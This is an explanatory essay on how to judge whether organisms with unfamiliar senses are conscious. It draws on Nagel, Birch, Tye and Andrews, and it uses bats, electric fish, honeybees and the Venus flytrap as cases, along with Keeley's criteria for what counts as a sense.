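# Judging whether an organism with unfamiliar senses is conscious, and what plants and animals can teach about it

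## What the question asks

An organism is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that organism. A creature that feels a burn, as well as reacting to it, is conscious in this sense. Philosophers, neuroscientists, comparative psychologists and animal welfare scientists all study which organisms besides humans are conscious. They now share a field of research but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, still disagree about its concepts and methods. The question seems hardest to answer when an organism senses the world in a way that people can't, by echo or electric field, or when it has no nervous system, like a plant whose leaves shut on an insect that brushes a hair.

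*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) made the wording "something it is like" standard, but the phrase is easy to misunderstand. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, meant "how it is for the subject himself", not a comparison, as when someone says a mango is a bit like a peach.

### Consciousness and its neighbours

In everyday speech, "conscious" often just means awake, or able to notice things and respond to them. Few people dispute that many kinds of animals are conscious in those senses. Philosophers also speak of access consciousness and self-consciousness. Information is access conscious, in Ned Block's term, when it is available for reasoning and controlling action. A creature is self-conscious when it is aware of itself as something that lasts through time. From here on, "consciousness" alone means phenomenal consciousness.

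Nobody has a definition of phenomenal consciousness that breaks it into simpler parts and that all sides accept, so Schwitzgebel defines it by example in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*. A headache, the taste of a drink, an imagined tune, sudden fear on the road and a dream all have it. The growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, and the ability to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four" while nobody is asking all lack it. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the first group shares and the second lacks. This definition works only if readers all pick out the same feature, which Schwitzgebel openly assumes.

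This definition is attractive because it leaves open whether other creatures are conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines touching a finger to a snail's eyestalk. If "conscious" meant sensitive to stimuli, the snail would be conscious by definition, and so would the Venus flytrap. If it meant able to report one's own states through sophisticated introspection, the snail would be ruled out by definition.

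Sensing here means detecting some feature of the surroundings and responding to it, whether or not any experience comes with the response. At least in humans, sensing can't be enough for consciousness, because people sense some things without experiencing them. In a procedure that psychologists call masking, an experimenter shows a picture for a few milliseconds and quickly covers it with another. The viewer has no visual experience of the first picture, yet it may still affect what the viewer does later.

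Intelligence is also distinct from consciousness. Some critics of insect consciousness hold that insects are "natural zombies", which perform sophisticated feats of cognition but experience nothing. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) reports that these critics often argue that engineers could build a robot to do the same things, and nobody would think the robot conscious. The critics may be wrong about insects, but their view does not contradict itself, which is enough to show that intelligence and consciousness are different concepts. Nagel thought that animals can have experiences without any language or thought.

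Intelligence, or access to information, may still be a sign of consciousness, even though it is not the same thing. Fever and influenza can each occur without the other, but a doctor still takes a patient's temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison for access consciousness, and it also applies to intelligence in general. Whether either is a symptom of consciousness depends on evidence about how they occur together.

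Sentience is narrower than consciousness. Usage varies, but the word most usefully means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature might in principle experience colours and sounds without any of them feeling good or bad, and it would then be conscious without being sentient.

Nociception, the detection of damage, is easy to confuse with pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines it as the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli. The University of California, San Francisco page *Nociception versus Pain* lists a rise in blood pressure and the reflex withdrawal of a limb as possible effects, and these can occur without pain. Because plants have no neurons, they have no nociception in this strict sense, however they react to a wound. IASP's definition of pain, revised in 2020, describes an unpleasant experience with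 a sensory and an emotional side. The accompanying notes say that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to establish pain and that inability to communicate does not rule it out. So neither the firing of a hooked fish's damage detectors nor its silence settles whether it is in pain.

### One mind from the inside

All of this rests on an older difficulty, the problem of other minds. A woman with a toothache feels the pain, but her dentist has to infer it from how she holds her jaw, her wincing and what she tells him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* presents this asymmetry as one main source of the problem, since people mostly know their own thoughts and feelings directly but know anyone else's only through behaviour.

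Better instruments would not obviously help. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that even telepathy would be "no better than the telephone". If telepathy gave a dentist an ache exactly like his patient's, the ache he felt would be his own, and he would still be inferring hers. Ayer contrasted this with knowledge of the past. A historian could have been born early enough to see the Battle of Hastings, but no one could have been another person. We therefore have to judge every case except our own by what John Stuart Mill called "outward signs", and philosophers have proposed several ways to justify inferring a mind from them.

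Doubt about other people's minds can be everyday or radical. Everyday doubt is about what someone feels, such as whether a colleague is annoyed or only tired. Radical doubt is about whether anyone else feels anything, or whether they are all automata that move as if they did. Hospitals and courts operate on the assumption that other people have feelings. People describe their experiences to each other in fine detail, and what they say mostly fits their facial expressions and behavior, which would be very odd if they felt nothing.

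Doubt about whether a bee has any experience at all is as sweeping as the radical doubt, but people hold it seriously and act on it. A biologist can doubt that bees feel anything while having no such doubts about a colleague. Bees cannot tell us whether they feel anything, and attempts to teach human-like languages to animals, even great apes, have never produced the sort of conversation that would settle the matter. Legislators who write animal welfare laws still have to decide which animals to cover.

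### Whether, and what

When most people consider an animal that hunts by echo, they ask what that must be like. This combines two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Distribution Question (which animals are conscious) and the Phenomenological Question (what their experiences, if any, are like).

Nagel's bat example is about the Phenomenological Question. Nagel assumed that bats have experience because they are mammals, and he saw no more reason to doubt it of them than of mice, pigeons or whales. He wanted an animal that readers would agree has experience, but whose experience they could not imagine. He chose bats over wasps or flounders because people gradually lose faith that there is any experience there as they consider animals further from humans on the tree of life.

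Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. A bat emits rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and its brain matches the outgoing calls with the returning echoes. This lets it tell the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things with a precision comparable to human sight. Nagel saw no reason to suppose that this feels like anything a human being has experienced. He argued that imagining himself with webbed arms and bad eyesight, spending the day upside down in an attic, would at best show him what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He could imagine only by drawing on human experience, and adding to that experience or subtracting from it would not give him the bat's.

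The failure is only partial, despite the essay's reputation. Nagel allowed that people can ascribe general kinds of experience to the bat from its structure and behaviour. Sonar is a sort of three-dimensional forward perception, and bats presumably have some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But people cannot grasp the specific character of these experiences. Nagel noted that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or by tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine the bat's much finer sonar. He argued that nobody can even conceive of a bat's experience without taking up the bat's point of view, and that whoever manages this only partly will have only a partial conception. He denied that his point was that nobody can know what it is like.

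None of this is a reason to doubt that the bat has experiences. Nagel imagined intelligent Martians who cannot conceive of human experience and conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. Humans know the Martians would be wrong, and humans thinking about bats are in the same position as the Martians.

If the privacy of experience supports any scepticism, it is about what a bat's experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that doubting whether bats are conscious requires the further premise that consciousness explains no behaviour except speech. That is a strong claim. Nagel doubted that having experience implies anything about how an organism behaves, and he thought it very difficult to say in general what counts as evidence of experience. But he accepted that conscious states cause behaviour, and if they do, behaviour might in principle be a clue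 to them.

The Distribution Question may have no clean answer for some animals, because consciousness may have borderline cases, as baldness does. A bolder view, illusionism, is that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist even in humans. Either view would change the form of the final verdict but might not change the research much, since even an illusionist can ask which animals have whatever humans mistake for consciousness.

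### The bat and the bee

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares Nagel's bat with the honeybee. The bat has a sense that is foreign to most people, but it is a close enough relative that they readily accept there is something it is like to be one. Bees get about by vision and smell, which are broadly familiar, yet there is serious debate over whether being a bee is like anything. Bees are very distant relatives of humans, and their nervous systems have a radically different layout and far fewer neurons. Birch's round figures are 1 million neurons for a bee and 100 billion for a human. More exact counts show a similar contrast. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a worker honeybee, and *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors...* gives 86 billion for the human brain, or roughly a hundred thousand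 human neurons for each one in the bee.

A strange sense and doubt about consciousness can each occur without the other. The blind people in Nagel's footnote are a clearer example than the bat, because their sonar is unfamiliar to nearly everyone else, yet nobody doubts that they are conscious.

Bees are an opposite case that supports the same point, because they turned out to have a sense less familiar than vision and smell. *The bee, the flower, and the electric field* reviews evidence that bumblebees and honeybees can detect weak electric fields in air. Bees tend to build up a positive charge as they fly, while flowers are typically negative. According to *Weak anthropogenic electric fields affect honeybee foraging*, the field probably pushes on hairs and on an organ in the antennae, activating the same nerve pathways as touch or moving air. The discovery made bees seem stranger, but it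 is hard to see why it should make them more or less likely to be conscious, since it was about what they detect.

How hard an experience is to imagine depends partly on the imaginer's own senses. Evolutionary distance is a different reason for doubt, because it weakens the presumption that similar behaviour has similar internal causes. People disagree about how much it weakens it.

### Three organisms and an order of work

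*Gnathonemus petersii*, a weakly electric fish from the muddy rivers and lakes of Central and West Africa, forages at night. *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration* (Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera, 2023) describes how an organ near its tail emits brief electric pulses and receptors in its skin detect the distortions that objects within about one body length make in the resulting field. The honeybee, with at most a million neurons, can learn to recognise pictures of human faces and can do simple counting. The Venus flytrap, a carnivorous plant, has no neurons. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation to trigger Venus flytrap closure* (Burri, Saikia and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule that its trap shuts after two touches to its sensory hairs within 30 seconds. Each touch produces an action potential, an all-or-nothing electrical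 pulse of a kind that nerve cells also produce.

More than 500 scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in the weeks after its launch in 2024. It states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. That includes the electric fish and the honeybee, but the declaration is only about animals, so it doesn't address the flytrap. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has argued that the declaration overstates the support even for mammals and birds.

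Judging any of the three takes several steps. An observer first needs some ground for inferring another mind, since without it no behaviour can count for or against one. Next, the observer needs to know what the organism can sense, because a test that relies on a cue it can't detect will show nothing, and a cue that the experimenter has overlooked may explain a performance that looks clever. The observer can then choose which behaviour would be evidence and check whether the organism might produce it through unconscious processing, as people do with masked pictures. The last step is to weigh the results, along with any signs that are missing. Comparison with other organisms can help along the way, and the flytrap is useful for catching errors. If it passes a test for consciousness, either the test is too easy or most people are wrong to assume that the plant isn't conscious.

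## Ways of inferring that another creature has a mind

### From one's own case

In 1865 John Stuart Mill asked how he knew that the people he saw walking and talking had any feelings. He began with the one case he knew from the inside. In himself he could follow three steps: something changed in his body, he felt something, and he behaved in a certain way. In other people he could observe only the first and the third. Because these went together in them as regularly as in him, he concluded that feelings came in between there too. This is the argument from analogy:

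1. In my own case, changes in my body cause feelings, and the feelings cause behaviour.
2. Other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do.
3. So other people probably have feelings.

Critics complain that inferring other minds from one's own generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares it to noticing a box of Kleenex in one car on the freeway and inferring that two hundred similar cars each have one. The usual defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to A. J. Ayer, is that people observe the link between feeling and behaviour repeatedly and in many settings. They do, but each person's observations of that link all come from one individual.

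Alec Hyslop has a better reply, which is that a single case can be enough when there is good reason to expect others to be like it. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a metal does not need to test a hundred more. Hyslop thinks a person's own case can work in the same way, provided that the reasoning runs from causes to effects. Reasoning from another person's wince back to pain is less secure, because the wince might have a purely physical cause with no pain involved. But similar causes have similar effects, so if a certain state of my body causes me pain, the same state in someone else's body should cause them pain.

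Some philosophers object that nobody could ever check the conclusion. Hyslop and Frank Jackson answered that nobody could refute it either, and that it isn't obvious why checking should matter. Norman Malcolm, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, attacked the first premise by denying that anyone learns what pain is from their own case. If the word "pain" referred only to something private, he argued, there would be no difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to. On his view, behaviour is part of what gives the word its meaning, not a symptom of something hidden. Even if he was right, someone would still have to work out which behaviour in a bee is relevantly like the human behaviour that goes with the word.

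The philosopher Kristin Andrews sets out the version for animals in *The Animal Mind*:

1. All humans who have minds share some set of properties, M.
2. Members of another species have M.
3. So members of that species probably have minds.

Andrews points out that an inference from humans to other animals starts from a sample of over six billion people instead of one. But each person can directly observe only their own mind, so using the larger sample requires already accepting an argument that other humans have minds. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan described the two steps in 1894, first from oneself to other humans and then from humans to other animals. Any weakness in the first step also weakens the second.

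The main difficulty is choosing M, the property to treat as evidence of a mind. Andrews notes that being female is one of her own properties, but nobody would use that as M. Better candidates include solving problems, hiding from predators and a type of brain activity, but each needs a separate argument that it is connected to having a mind. Language is the strongest candidate, but no other species has full language, and neither do human infants.

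The analogy weakens as the creature becomes less like a person. Andrews mentions octopuses, which have more neurons in their arms than in their small central brains; dolphins, which echolocate; and honeybees, which live in colonies with sterile workers. Echolocation by itself does not weaken the case for a mind, since some blind people find their way by clicking. A radically different nervous system does weaken it, especially in Hyslop's version, which relies on similar bodily causes. On that version, a bee could behave as a person does and still provide very little evidence of a mind.

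An unfamiliar sense can mislead observers if they define the ability they are testing for too narrowly. People and chimpanzees can easily recognise by sight an object that they have only touched. Dolphins don't seem to use touch to recognise objects, so they might fail a test of this. But a dolphin that has echolocated on a strange shape behind a screen underwater can pick the shape out by sight in the air. It can match an object across two senses, but one of them is a sense that people lack.

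The primatologist Frans de Waal and the philosopher Elliott Sober try to strengthen the analogy with evolutionary theory. They argue that when two related species share a trait, it is simpler to suppose that it has the same cause in both than that it arose twice by different routes. The argument helps most with close relatives. Andrews asks how recent a common ancestor has to be for the argument to work, a question that matters a great deal for bees.

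### The best explanation

Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what their instruments show, even though nobody can see one. Someone might believe in other minds for the same kind of reason:

1. A creature behaves in a certain way.
2. The best available explanation is that it has a mind.
3. So it probably has one.

The philosopher Robert Pargetter preferred this argument because it does not generalise from his own case. It can also apply to animals that behave quite unlike people. He considered three rival explanations of human behaviour and found them all implausible: that God controls other people like puppets, that he alone has mental states behind his behaviour, and that other people have minds of an entirely different kind from his. The third is hard to believe about a neighbour, but it is a little closer to what Nagel thought about a bat's sonar experience. A bat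 with a very different mind would still have a mind, so the difference would not count against its being conscious.

Andrew Melnyk doubted that we could infer other people's feelings from their behavior without drawing on our own experience. Physicists can posit electrons without any earlier knowledge of them, but someone watching people laugh and flinch would have little reason to explain this behavior by feelings unless they already knew from their own case that feelings have such effects. Melnyk thought a full answer to the problem of other minds might need to combine several approaches.

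The rival explanations are far-fetched for people but often not for animals, and the strength of the second premise depends on which rivals have been ruled out. As Andrews observes, showing that an animal isn't a robot controlled by aliens does very little to show that it has a mind. Her example is the ant *Ectatomma ruidum*. When a nest's food stores are low or merely sufficient, its guards attack neighbouring ants that try to enter. When food is abundant, they let the neighbours in, and the ants exchange food. This looks like flexible social behaviour, but an observer would have to rule out that the ants simply become more aggressive when food is scarce, which might produce much the same behaviour.

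Research on dogs shows how to test a rival explanation. Rico, a border collie, could fetch about 200 objects by name. The psychologist Paul Bloom suggested that Rico might have learned each name as a command to fetch that object, without understanding that it referred to anything. Researchers then taught another border collie, Chaser, over a thousand names and three verbs, for taking an object in her mouth, touching it with a paw and touching it with her nose. She responded perfectly to combinations of verb and noun she had never heard, which she could not have done if she understood every noun as an order to fetch.

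That is strong evidence that Chaser separates the name of a thing from what to do with it. It is much weaker evidence that she has experiences, because the explanation does not involve experience. James (2009) writes in *Phenomenology and the Problem of Animal Minds* that animals seem a special challenge partly because non-conscious processes might, at least in principle, explain everything they do.

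Inferring consciousness from behaviour requires assuming that consciousness does something, and researchers disagree about what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposed functions, including forming justified beliefs, letting an animal compare very different experiences on a common scale, and managing a body with many moving parts. Several of these proposals could be true together, but until someone shows which are, it is hard to say which behaviour consciousness would explain best.

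Unfamiliar senses also make it harder to infer a mind from behaviour, because an observer may not consider the right explanation. Someone who watched an electric fish swim around obstacles in muddy water, and did not know it could sense them electrically, might conclude that it had memorised the riverbed.

### Seeing that a creature has a mind

Few people who live with a dog remember inferring that it had a mind. According to Dale Jamieson, an American philosopher, that is because they didn't. He sees no need for "heavy philosophical or scientific artillery" to prove that animals think. Andrews reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

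1. People reasonably believe that some other animals have minds.
2. They believe it either because they infer it or because they directly perceive it.
3. They do not infer it.
4. So they directly perceive it.
5. If they directly perceive it, they know it.
6. So people know that some other animals have minds.

Jamieson argues that philosophers treat animal minds as a different problem from human ones without justifying the difference. He thinks people get better at seeing what a human or an animal feels when they know that individual's history, relationships and way of life.

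*On Direct Social Perception* distinguishes two things that seeing a mind might mean. Perception might represent other people's mental states, as it represents shape and colour, or it might lead people to believe, without reasoning, that someone is sad. The paper argues that the second idea is more promising.

Andrews is sympathetic to Jamieson, but she links perception to explanation. Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* quotes her as saying that people see mind when having a mind best explains what an individual does. This makes direct perception easier to defend, because an observer can ask whether a mind is the best explanation. But the observer must then consider rival explanations, which Jamieson hoped to avoid.

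Critics attack the third and fifth premises. A thirsty traveller may think he sees water in the desert, and people see faces in clouds. Young children attribute minds very freely. Andrews describes a child who blames a "bad" rose bush for scratching her. As children grow up, they learn to stop attributing minds to rose bushes and stuffed toys, so first impressions can't settle whether something has a mind, least of all a plant.

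Fred Dretske's theory of perception suggests when an impression of another creature's feelings is reliable. Dretske held that one can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. In the same way, Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, provided that he would not look angry to her unless he was. Tom's wife may well meet that condition. A beekeeper who thinks an agitated bee looks angry can't be sure of meeting it, because nobody knows whether a bee would look the same if it felt nothing. Dretske thought that people presuppose that Tom has a mind, and he did not claim that they can see this.

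John McDowell held that genuinely expressive behaviour can give an observer knowledge of a mind, despite the sceptic's doubts. He accepted that some behaviour only appears expressive and that observers can mistake it for the genuine kind. His view works well enough against a sceptic about other people, whose behaviour McDowell thinks is often expressive, but it helps little with bees, because people disagree about whether a bee's behaviour expresses anything.

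Direct perception helps least with creatures that people can't get to know. Andrews mentions amoebas, which are too small, and giant squid, which are too elusive. People also can't feel the electric fish's pulses without equipment, so an observer at the tank would miss anything it expressed in them.

### The same effect and the same cause

The philosopher Michael Tye has proposed a rule that keeps the appeal of analogy but makes the inference automatic unless something blocks it. He calls it Newton's rule. Applied to pain, it runs:

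1. In humans, a harmful stimulus causes pain, and the pain causes a certain behaviour.
2. An animal behaves in the same way, or very similarly, after the same stimulus.
3. Nothing known about the animal defeats the inference.
4. So one is entitled to conclude that pain causes the behaviour in the animal too.

A defeater is a reason to think that the behaviour has a different cause in the animal, one that does not involve pain. For example, if a doll cries "ouch", the recording inside it is a defeater, because it fully explains the cry.

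Under Tye's rule, people infer causes from effects, which Hyslop warned against. Tye can accept that similar effects sometimes have different causes, because he claims only that people may assume the same cause until they find evidence of another. This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

Without the third premise, the rule would be far too permissive. Rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can learn to avoid harmful stimuli, and so can a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Few people would conclude without further evidence that either is in pain. But applying the premise requires deciding what counts as a defeater, and Birch argues that this requires some theory of consciousness.

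Birch uses the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, as his test case. Sceptics about consciousness in fish and insects tend to count the lack of a cortex as a defeater, a reason not to infer consciousness from behaviour. Tye disagrees, citing children born with most of their cortex missing who still seem to recognise people and respond emotionally. He seems to assume that lacking a structure is no defeater if humans who lack it are conscious. But clear evidence that such humans are conscious would also support a theory that consciousness doesn't need a cortex. So Tye, who wanted to avoid relying on any theory, needs the same evidence as a theorist.

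The difficulty is worse for insects. They lack a cortex and, strictly speaking, a midbrain, and their whole nervous system is laid out differently. Tye denies that any of these differences defeats the inference from similar behaviour to consciousness. Birch replies that only a theory of which differences matter could justify this denial. Such a theory would have to give the minimum requirements for consciousness, which is harder than finding one set of sufficient conditions. Deciding whether two behaviours are similar in the right way also takes some theory.

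Birch's objection is less persuasive for the doll, because nobody needs a theory of consciousness to dismiss its cry when the doll's whole mechanism is known and was built to imitate. The objection is strong for bees, because researchers know only part of the bees' mechanism and disagree about whether that part excludes experience.

Even with an agreed list of defeaters, the rule would apply only where people and the animal respond similarly to the same kind of stimulus. It could apply to a fish that rubs an injured spot, but not to an electric fish that changes its pulses in response to a distorted field, because people do nothing comparable.

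### Starting from a theory

Birch calls Tye's strategy theory-neutral, although he thinks it fails to be neutral. The opposite strategy, which he calls theory-heavy, is to work out what makes humans conscious and then look for the same thing in animals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended this in the 1990s, on the ground that human consciousness is the only kind nobody doubts. The argument has a simple form:

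1. In humans, a certain process is enough for consciousness.
2. What is enough in humans is enough in any animal.
3. A particular animal has that process.
4. So the animal is conscious.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed with others, is a leading candidate for the first premise. According to the theory, many systems in the brain process information locally and unconsciously. A broadcasting mechanism, the workspace, combines some of this information from perception, emotion and memory and sends it to systems for speech, planning, reasoning and decision-making. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace. For example, a driver's brain may register a red light locally, but the driver experiences the light only once that information is available for braking, remembering and telling a passenger.

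Experimenters have good evidence that the workspace exists. They can show people the same picture repeatedly, in conditions where they report seeing it only some of the time, and compare brain activity between the two cases. Philosophers mostly ask whether the workspace is the same thing as consciousness. People might have experiences outside it that they can't report, and experiments that rely on reports could hardly detect them.

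Birch argues that even if global workspace theory is right about humans, it wouldn't settle much about animals. On a cautious reading, the theory describes only how conscious and unconscious processing differ in healthy adults who can report their experiences, so it implies nothing about bees. On an ambitious reading, any creature with a global workspace is conscious. But no other animal has the full human set of systems that receive the broadcast, because none has human speech. An animal can presumably be conscious without speech, but it is unclear whether it could also be conscious without long-term planning or the ability to think about other minds. If almost any broadcast is enough, very simple robots are conscious. Experiments on people who have all of these systems don't show which ones are unnecessary for consciousness.

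The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that if global workspace theory is the whole truth about human consciousness, there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious. In his view, their minds resemble the human workspace to different degrees, and there is nothing more to find out. Birch is not convinced, but he agrees that the theory alone can't show where to draw the line.

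The second premise is also weak, because consciousness might have more than one mechanism. Branding imagines someone who studies only corkscrews with two levers and concludes that a bottle opener needs a screw. A dinner guest then brings an opener that works by pumping air under the cork. The owner of the corkscrews can correct the theory by trying the new opener on a bottle, but there is no comparable test for consciousness. Researchers seem to need a general theory to learn which creatures are conscious, but they also seem to need to know which creatures are conscious before they can build that theory.

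Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about snails. Suppose human consciousness turns out to involve three features of the brain, and a snail has rough counterparts of all three. A theory based on human reports would not show whether the counterparts are close enough for the snail to be conscious.

### The midbrain and the dilemma

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory would cover many more animals. It locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, a much older part of the brain that lies below the cortex. Merker emphasises the superior colliculus, which combines information from several senses and helps an animal turn towards things. In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein applied the theory to insects, arguing that a region of the insect brain called the central complex does the same job. Both structures model the moving animal in its surroundings and send the results to the systems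 that control movement. If that is enough for consciousness in vertebrates, they reasoned, it should be enough in insects.

The human evidence is the weak point in Merker's argument. He relied heavily on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. He interviewed carers and analysed thousands of their emails. The children turned towards things, seemed to recognise familiar people and reacted emotionally to their brothers and sisters. Carers are well placed to notice such reactions. But the children had varying amounts of cortex left, which may have produced the behaviour, and they could not report any experience.

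Blindsight suggests that a working midbrain is not enough for conscious vision. People with this condition have damage to the main visual area of the cortex but an intact midbrain. They may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field and still guess better than chance about what is there. The inference depends on their reports being accurate.

Barron and Klein also cited a 2012 brain-imaging study of people waking from anaesthesia, by Jaakko Långsjö and colleagues. The midbrain was important in regaining consciousness, but so was part of the cortex. The researchers counted people as conscious when they opened their eyes on command, but unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands too.

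Anyone who claims that either set of patients is conscious has to argue by analogy, from the fact that they behave as conscious people do. A sceptic who rejects that argument for bees can reject it for these patients too. The theory's evidence therefore depends on analogy, which the theory was supposed to replace.

The general problem, which Birch calls the dilemma of demandingness, is that the human evidence is weaker for conditions that more animals could meet. Researchers have good evidence that a healthy human brain with its full workspace is enough for consciousness, because people with such brains can describe what they experience, but no other animal meets that condition. Many animals would meet a weaker condition, such as having a working midbrain. To show that the weaker condition is enough, though, researchers have to study people who have little more than a midbrain, and those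 people can't describe their experiences.

Given this dilemma, an argument that uses either theory to conclude that bees are conscious is no stronger than the evidence from these patients, which is currently weak. The dilemma does not show that either theory is false.

### A smaller assumption

Birch's own proposal, which he calls theory-light, starts from the facilitation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, when a creature perceives something consciously, a cluster of mental abilities becomes easier to apply to that thing than if the creature had perceived it unconsciously, with the stimulus, the difficulty of the task and everything else held fixed. Birch intends this to be true of conscious perception in general, given the laws of nature, and not only in people.

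Birch would treat a cluster of abilities as evidence of consciousness if they come and go together, depending on whether perception is conscious. His candidates are all forms of learning, such as linking two events separated by a gap in time. Any one of them might occur without consciousness, but he compares them to the symptoms of a disease, which are stronger evidence the more of them a doctor finds.

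Birch's approach avoids the dilemma because he never claims that the abilities are enough for consciousness. It also reduces the need for a list of defeaters, since only abilities that human experiments have linked to consciousness count as evidence. Learning to avoid harm would not qualify merely because people often do it consciously.

The assumption is small, but it rules out, among other things, the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition. T. H. Huxley defended a stronger version of that view in 1874, arguing that consciousness causes nothing in people or animals. He had found that frogs with a severed spinal cord, or with large parts of the brain removed, could still do much of what they did before, and he inferred that consciousness was superfluous. At most, this shows that frogs don't need consciousness for those particular movements. William James replied in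 1890 that burning hurts but breathing doesn't. If pain and pleasure had no effects, natural selection could not have matched them to what is bad and good for an animal, and burns might just as well have felt delightful. Birch adds a simpler point: people can report what they perceive consciously but not what they perceive unconsciously, which is hard to explain if consciousness has no effects.

The hypothesis also rules out the view that consciousness helps only with accurate verbal report. This is a more serious rival, because it fits the fact that people can report their experiences. If it were true, no test could detect consciousness in an animal that can't speak. Birch responds with experiments suggesting that people need awareness for some kinds of learning that don't involve speech. Researchers still dispute some of those results, so this part of his case could weaken.

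Birch argues that his hypothesis is compatible with all the popular theories of consciousness, whether they emphasise the cortex, the midbrain or global broadcasting. He includes integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on animal consciousness, which Birch co-wrote, is more guarded. It says that people sympathetic to that theory doubt that any functional marker is relevant. They could accept that consciousness makes learning easier in humans and still not count learning as evidence that bees are conscious.

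Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka make a slightly larger assumption than Birch, tying consciousness to a specific set of advanced learning abilities. More people will disagree with this assumption, but it gives researchers a definite list of abilities to test for, whereas Birch's list changes with the human evidence.

The most troubling objection is that consciousness may have different functions in different lineages, just as a tongue shapes speech in humans and collects scents in snakes. Perhaps consciousness helps people to learn about gaps in time, but does something else in a distant relative, or the relative learns about gaps without it. Birch expects the brain structures behind consciousness to vary a great deal between distant groups of animals, and a critic can ask why its effects on cognition should vary any less. The human experiments can't answer that because they involve only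 one species.

Some researchers doubt that consciousness has a single function even in people, since dreaming may serve a different purpose from waking experience. One response is to look for a particular state whose effects are better understood, rather than for consciousness in general. Pain may be such a state.

Birch's best reply to the worry about lineages is that we can test bees for the pattern found in people. In people, these abilities go together, and one procedure can switch them all off while leaving simpler learning intact. If the same were true of bees, it would be a strange coincidence for consciousness to have nothing to do with it. If the abilities didn't go together in bees, the human evidence would be a poor guide to them. When Birch wrote, nobody had run these tests, and he took neither side in the debate about bees. The tests could reveal only consciousness that works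 roughly as it does in people.

### Which ground to use

Which grounds to use for inferring a mind depends mainly on the creature, and more than one can apply. Someone who knows a dog or a chimpanzee well can reasonably rely on what they see, and the animal's close shared ancestry with humans supports that judgment. Shared ancestry also makes the analogy with humans good for bats, whatever their sonar is like. Perception is less trustworthy for bats because few people ever get to know one.

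Tye's rule is a sensible place to start with the electric fish, as long as the evidence concerns something the fish shares with people, such as injury. Anyone who uses the rule should explain why they don't count the fish's lack of a cortex as a defeater. Merker's theory would help, since a fish has a midbrain, but only for those who accept his evidence from patients.

The facilitation hypothesis is the best choice for the honeybee. The bee is too distant from humans for a simple analogy, its behaviour has too many rival explanations, and the theories that would count it as conscious have weak support in humans. With the facilitation hypothesis, experimenters at least know what to look for and what would count as failure.

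The Venus flytrap has no brain, so we can't look for a workspace or a midbrain in it. But inference to the best explanation and the facilitation hypothesis can still apply, because neither is stated in terms of neurons. If a plant learned in the right ways, we would have some reason to take seriously the possibility that it is conscious, unless a simpler explanation fully accounted for its behaviour.

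## Finding out what an organism senses, and what a rich sense shows

Aristotle counted five senses and apparently thought no animal could have any others. He knew of the torpedo, an electric fish that made fishermen's arms feel heavy as they pulled in their nets. But he had no concept of electricity, as Brian Keeley points out in *Nonhuman Animal Senses* (2013), so he could say little about the torpedo except that it was odd. The German physiologist Johannes Müller proposed an electric sense in the 1830s, but according to Keeley, biologists did not have enough evidence for one until the 1960s.

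Researchers can find out what an animal senses without knowing what the sense feels like, or whether it feels like anything. In the nineteenth century, the Austrian physiologist Alois Kreidl did this for balance in crustaceans. Some crustaceans put grains of sand into small sacs in their bodies after they moult. Kreidl gave them iron filings instead, which let him control the pull on the grains with an electromagnet. When he switched it on nearby, the animals turned their backs away from it, as if gravity were now pulling towards the magnet. Animals with only their eyes covered stayed upright, but they tumbled head over heels if their sacs were also removed.

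### What counts as a separate sense

In 1962 the British philosopher Paul Grice considered four ways to tell one sense from another: by the properties it reveals, such as colour or pitch; by the character of the experience; by the physical stimulus; and by the organ and its connections to the brain. The second is no use to a biologist with a fish, and the first is not much better. Gray (2012) explains that Keeley drops both and looks instead at how biologists who study animal senses actually identify them. Keeley ends up with four criteria:

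- **Physics:** there is a physical signal outside the nervous system for the sense to respond to.
- **Neurobiology:** the animal has an organ that responds to the signal and passes the result to its nervous system.
- **Behaviour:** the animal can tell apart two things that differ only in that signal.
- **Dedication:** the organ evolved, or developed, to do this job.

Keeley holds that something is a sense if and only if it meets all four criteria. The last criterion excludes abilities that arise by accident. People can tell whether a battery is charged by touching it to their tongue, but humans don't have an electric sense, because the tongue did not evolve to detect electrical sources. Biologists make the same distinction when they call any response to a stimulus "detection" but use "reception" only when the animal has a dedicated organ.

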